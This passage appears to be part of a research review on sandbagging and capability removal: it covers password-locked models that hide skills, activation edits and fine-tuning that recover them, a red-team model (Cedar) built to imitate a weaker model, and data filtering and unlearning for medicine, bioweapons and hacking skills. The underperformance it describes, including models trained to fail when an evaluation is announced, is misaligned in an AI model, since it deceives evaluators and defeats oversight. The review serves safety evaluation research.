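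Steering, as in the experiments that suppressed coding, adds the same vector at every position. Le and colleagues instead set the activation's position along a direction to a chosen value:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · v) × v + t × v

Here v is a unit vector pointing from the average locked activation to the average unlocked one. The dot product is the activation's current position along v, and t is the average position along v when the model answers honestly. The operation replaces the current position with t and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

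In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked activations were at about −28 along the direction and the unlocked ones at +68. As the researchers moved the position from locked to unlocked, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near +31, and then rose sharply. Deleting the direction sets the position to 0, below that threshold. In this model, it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy on average. Steering can also fail if the added vector is too short to reach the threshold.

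Le and colleagues locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on new questions about school science. The table shows the lowest and highest average recovery among the eleven.

| Method | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Setting the position along v, in five layers | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Deleting the direction | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% to 3% |
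| Setting a random direction | 0% to 1% |

The edit changes no weights and contains no information about individual questions, so it can't have taught the models the answers. Two to five pairs of honest and locked examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found on school science questions also restored most of the accuracy on hazardous biology questions, so it seems to represent withholding in general more than any particular subject.

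These locks may have been unusually easy to open. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap between the locked and unlocked scores was 98 points, so the locked score was at most 2%. A model can score that low only if it works out nearly every right answer and then picks another. The edit therefore only had to change what the model did with an answer it had already found. A model that imitates a weaker one may not work out the right answer at all. Le and colleagues tested this kind of lock on code, scoring the programs by running them. The edit recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialised for code, but 39% in a general one.

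Tan and colleagues investigated where in the network to make the edit. In their account, early layers encode that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this information to determine the answer. An edit made too early gets overwritten, and one made too late can't change the answer. Editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96%.

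Circuit breaking, a lock that is harder to remove, scrambles the activations in many layers whenever the password is missing. Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit recovered almost nothing from models locked this way. Le and colleagues tested the edit on one that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 89% of the gap as measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, but the text the model wrote was largely incoherent, and recovery was 35% when the researchers required a coherent answer. A score from a single token can therefore exaggerate recovery as well as forgetting.

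Niyigaba and colleagues also tested the models from *The Elicitation Game*, which are versions of Mistral 7B, and found that fine-tuning does not always work.

| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
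| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the two password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning on correct answers. The fine-tuning probably used too few examples, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. No single method was best on all four models, so an evaluator who tried only one could easily have concluded that a skill was missing.

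### Would loss on domain text reveal the skill?

The main results of these studies are task scores. Those results do not include a locked model's loss on ordinary domain text with and without the password, which would be the most direct test of whether token prediction reveals that a model is hiding a capability. The way the locks work suggests that the answer depends on what the training changed.

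| How the model hides its skill | Expected loss on domain text | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Unchanged if the tester leaves out the instruction | Good prediction but poor answers |
| Training to give wrong or weak answers to questions | Perhaps little changed, since the training covers answers and not documents | Probably good prediction but poor answers |
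| Training to copy a weaker model's token probabilities | Close to the weaker model's loss | Poor prediction and poor answers |

In the first two cases, the mismatch could be a useful warning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that developers track the gap between a model's ability to predict text and its ability to generate it, and become suspicious if the gap grows. If a model can tell whether it wrote the preceding text, it could predict other people's work as well as it can and still do its own work badly. But a gap doesn't prove that a model is hiding a capability, because base models also predict text well and answer questions poorly when nobody has trained them to be assistants.

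Cedar belongs in the last row. Taylor and colleagues trained it to match the small model's full next-token probabilities on data that included chats and educational web pages as well as maths answers. If the imitation is good, Cedar's loss and top-1 accuracy on similar text are about the same as those of an honest 8-billion-parameter model. A tester using either measure would conclude that Cedar was about as capable as a small model. Yet the password, or training on a single demonstration, restores the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model.

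A model can thus predict tokens poorly while its skill is fully intact, as was the case with the distilled arithmetic and Korean models that relearned quickly. The red team deliberately produced this result in Cedar. Steering and pruning don't aim to imitate a weaker model, so Cedar shows that the result is possible but is not evidence that it is common.

### Are artificial locks too shallow?

Nobody has shown that a model that learned to hide a skill on its own would be as easy to unlock as a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a model that underperforms strategically might do so in ways that depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their strong models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover.

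*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this concern. It examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have a specific property, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. The training shifted the models' activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and adding an amplified version of this shift to the activations made the models write text resembling their training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces. None of the 33 models was password-locked, but most locks also come from training on a narrow set of examples.

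The password locks appear to be crude. Tan and colleagues inserted stored activations from a wrong password into their locked models, and this unlocked them as well as the right password did. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports that when models were instructed to hide a skill, training restored their performance mainly by making them worse at following the system prompt. The study abandoned models trained to hide a skill because even weak training methods undid the hiding.

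Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection with small networks that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the task before the lock, while others learned both together, so the lock was not a late addition. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small. Le and colleagues offer a similar reply for reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model for wrong answers during evaluations without showing it which wrong answer to give. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 4% when a prompt announced an evaluation, and the same kind of edit recovered 99% of the lost accuracy.

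These replies have limits. When Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning on freely written answers instead of single letters, they found that in three of four models, no edit restored the skill without damaging the text. A direction found in a model told to hide a skill recovered almost nothing in a password-locked model. To find the right direction, the tester needs examples of the model answering honestly, and a model that hides a skill without being told or trained to may never provide any. Fine-tuning doesn't need such examples, but Redwood Research notes that it may fail if a model's best way of doing a task is unlike anything a human would demonstrate.

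The objection matters less for a skill that a developer has tried to suppress, because the suppression doesn't depend on the model planning to hide anything. Most unlearning methods briefly fine-tune the model on narrow data, much like password locking. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning as one way a developer could accidentally create a sandbagging model. Locked models are a less reliable guide to pruning, because a lock leaves the whole skill in place, while deleting neurons may destroy part of it.

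## Models trained without the domain

If developers take a domain's material out of the training data, the model never gains the skill, unlike a password-locked model, in which the whole skill is present but hidden. Such a model shows what a tester should expect when there is almost nothing to uncover. Its loss on domain text should be high, its answers should stay poor however the tester asks for them, and fine-tuning should help only as fast as it teaches new material.

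### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models that were meant to learn biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models of an affordable size know too little about those subjects to show any effect.

Most earlier filters removed whole documents. But a model can pick up a subject from fragments, as GPT-2 did when it learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A document filter has to either let such fragments through or throw out the harmless text around them. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens, in four steps:

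1. Find medical features inside an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one topic. Other language models described these features and picked out about 600 medical ones.
2. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features respond to it far more strongly than usual. Then add neighbouring tokens that activate at least one of them, and repeat until nothing changes. This catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.
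3. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, because running Gemma over the entire training text would cost too much. The classifier reads in both directions, since the words on either side determine whether "virus" is a medical term or a computing one.
4. Train new models with the medical tokens either masked or removed. With masking, the model still reads these tokens but never learns to predict them. With removal, a placeholder takes their place.

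The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, so some medical text got through. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their filtered models are therefore close, but not identical, to models that never saw medicine.

Token filtering was also more precise. The researchers varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50% for models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering raised the loss on biology text less than document filtering did.

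### Converting loss into computation

The main experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To show how large a rise in medical loss was, Rathi and Radford converted it into computation:

Slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

The denominator comes from the unfiltered models. The researchers plotted their loss against their training computation, both on logarithmic scales, and read off the computation at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss. In an invented example, the unfiltered loss falls by 10% each time computation grows tenfold:

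| Training computation (units) | Loss without filtering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 |

If a filtered model needs 10,000 units of training to reach a loss of 3.60 and an unfiltered model needs only 10, the slowdown is a factor of 1,000.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. These large slowdowns correspond to much smaller increases in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. In the invented example, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a 50% rise in loss, and a 30-fold slowdown to a 17% rise.

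The figure of 7,000 may also rest on extrapolation. When developers balance model size and data in the usual way, training computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The largest model would have used about 870 times as much computation as the smallest, and a seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would train a model with about 20 million parameters. Unless the researchers used measurements from early in training, they must have extended the line past their smallest model. The large gap between the two kinds of filtering is more certain than the exact number.

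The conversion suits filtering better than it would suit steering or pruning, because filtering withholds training. But a filtered model has learned grammar and general vocabulary far better than the tiny unfiltered model with the same medical loss, so more of its loss must come from the medical terms themselves. It may therefore know even less medicine than the comparison suggests.

### Exam questions and written answers

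Rathi and Radford warn that comparing models by loss unfairly favors masking, because masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. They therefore also tested their largest models on questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Scores on other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the models' answers to commonly searched health questions. With token filtering, the answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, or up to twenty times by another figure in the paper. They were also three to four times less relevant and coherent. The models could produce medical words but almost always misused them, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering harmed the answers less.

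Loss and task scores both show that filtering worked, and loss and written answers show that token filtering worked better than document filtering. Exam scores show this difference less clearly, because document filtering already brought them close to chance. These tests were useful only at the largest model size, because smaller models scored too poorly even without filtering.

### The highest loss was the easiest to reverse

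Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations towards a random vector, to unfiltered models of the same sizes. At 1.8 billion parameters, reaching the unfiltered model's loss took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking and 13 times as many after removal. The paper's headline tenfold advantage therefore applies only to removal.

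Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a substantially higher medical loss than the filtered models. During fine-tuning, its loss dropped almost immediately, while theirs declined gradually. A developer who chose the method with the highest loss right after the intervention would have chosen RMU, which fine-tuning undid fastest. This is direct evidence against using the rise in loss to judge how thoroughly a capability has been removed.

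The comparison measured recovery only by loss, so it does not show how soon the models could answer medical questions again. It also tested only one unlearning method, and the more resistant methods from 2026, such as MLP Breaking with both of its additions, might have come closer to filtering.

### Three hundred million tokens of fine-tuning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger models and scored them on their answers to questions. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological weapons.

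The filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, as about 92% did in the main stage of pretraining. A classifier then checks the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as dangerous, so a sentence about covering a cough to stop pathogens spreading can stay. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

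The researchers tried two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with higher-quality text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used the classifier and removed 5.0% of the documents. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

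The filtered models scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to complete an answer instead of choosing a letter. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning reversed this order, as it did with RMU. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

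The filtered models also held up well during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. By contrast, in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored 92% of what Zephyr-7B had lost through RMU.

Three hundred million tokens is still little compared with pretraining. The documents that the strong filter removed from the main stage would total roughly 40 billion tokens, assuming average length. If even 1% of that text was relevant, the unfiltered model was trained on more relevant text than the fine-tuning supplied. The slow recovery is consistent with the filtered models having to learn the material from the beginning, but the experiment did not measure whether relearning takes as much training as learning the material in pretraining.

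O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### Missing facts and the skill of using them

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. They had another model write questions based on 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, which a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt.

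Filtering removed facts, but models learn to find answers in a passage from all of their training text, so removing one subject hardly affects that skill. If elicitation includes a search engine, a filtered model may be much more capable in practice than its unaided scores suggest. However, the questions required only reading comprehension. Planning an experiment from several papers would require judgement that no single abstract supplies, and a model without the background might do much worse at it.

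Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly stopped it from using the abstracts. But when the researchers also fine-tuned the models, none of the defences prevented them from answering correctly.

Filtering also works less well against tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works better when a behaviour requires precise information. A model can be rude without such information, but it can't state the steps of a laboratory procedure unless it has learned them, and only a small share of documents describe those steps.

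Coding falls between these cases. It requires facts, such as the name of a library function, but also methods that appear in millions of documents, such as breaking a problem into parts. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work best on skills that depend on rare facts. A narrow skill that draws mostly on common skills could survive even if every document about it were removed. The medical experiment does not settle this, because Rathi and Radford chose which tokens to filter by their connection to medical knowledge, and they note that other tokens may contribute to a capability without mentioning the subject.

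### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Filtering requires a developer to retrain a model from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* offers a partial workaround, in which a new network learns to copy an unlearned model's outputs.

The method works because the new network never receives the old weights. The unlearned model may still contain a mechanism for multiplication that it no longer uses. Because that mechanism doesn't affect the outputs, training the new network to copy them doesn't lead it to develop the same mechanism. Fine-tuning the old network to produce the same outputs would leave the mechanism in place, and later training could reactivate it.

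The version that needs less computation damages the old weights with noise instead of discarding them. Even at its strongest setting, it would save a developer who already has a trained model 20% to 40% of the computation needed for filtering and retraining. The developer would also not have to classify the whole training set. However, the evidence comes from small networks, with at most 500 million parameters according to O'Brien and colleagues.

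Distillation trains a new network on the unlearned model's outputs, so it can remove only what unlearning has already kept out of them. If the unlearned model still gives the forgotten answer in one sample out of ten, the new network will learn to do so too. Distillation should therefore work better when the skill is well hidden than when it still appears in some outputs. Cedar's skill was extremely well hidden, because the model imitated a smaller one unless the prompt contained a password. A new network trained on Cedar's answers without the password should inherit the poor performance but not the hidden skill.

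### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it had applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model whose weights it planned to release. Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws with more training after the main pretraining stage (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It attributed this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

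Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also includes the score of a competing open model from DeepSeek.

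| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks without the security material, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the drop is real, it is small compared with the improvement over Kimi K3. The version with the material scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the released version scored 48 points higher.

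One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, debugging and persistence, all of which general coding tasks teach. Another is that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned about security earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and the Korean summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) adds that Moonshot did no new pretraining. The model therefore still had whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in pretraining, and better general coding skills may have helped it use that knowledge. This makes Kimi K3.1 Pro a weaker test of filtering than the models that Rathi and Radford or O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch.

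Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model on security material and see how quickly its score rises. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet. The in-house tasks would be too few for it. There are only two lost tasks to regain, so one extra success would count as a recovered fraction of 50%.
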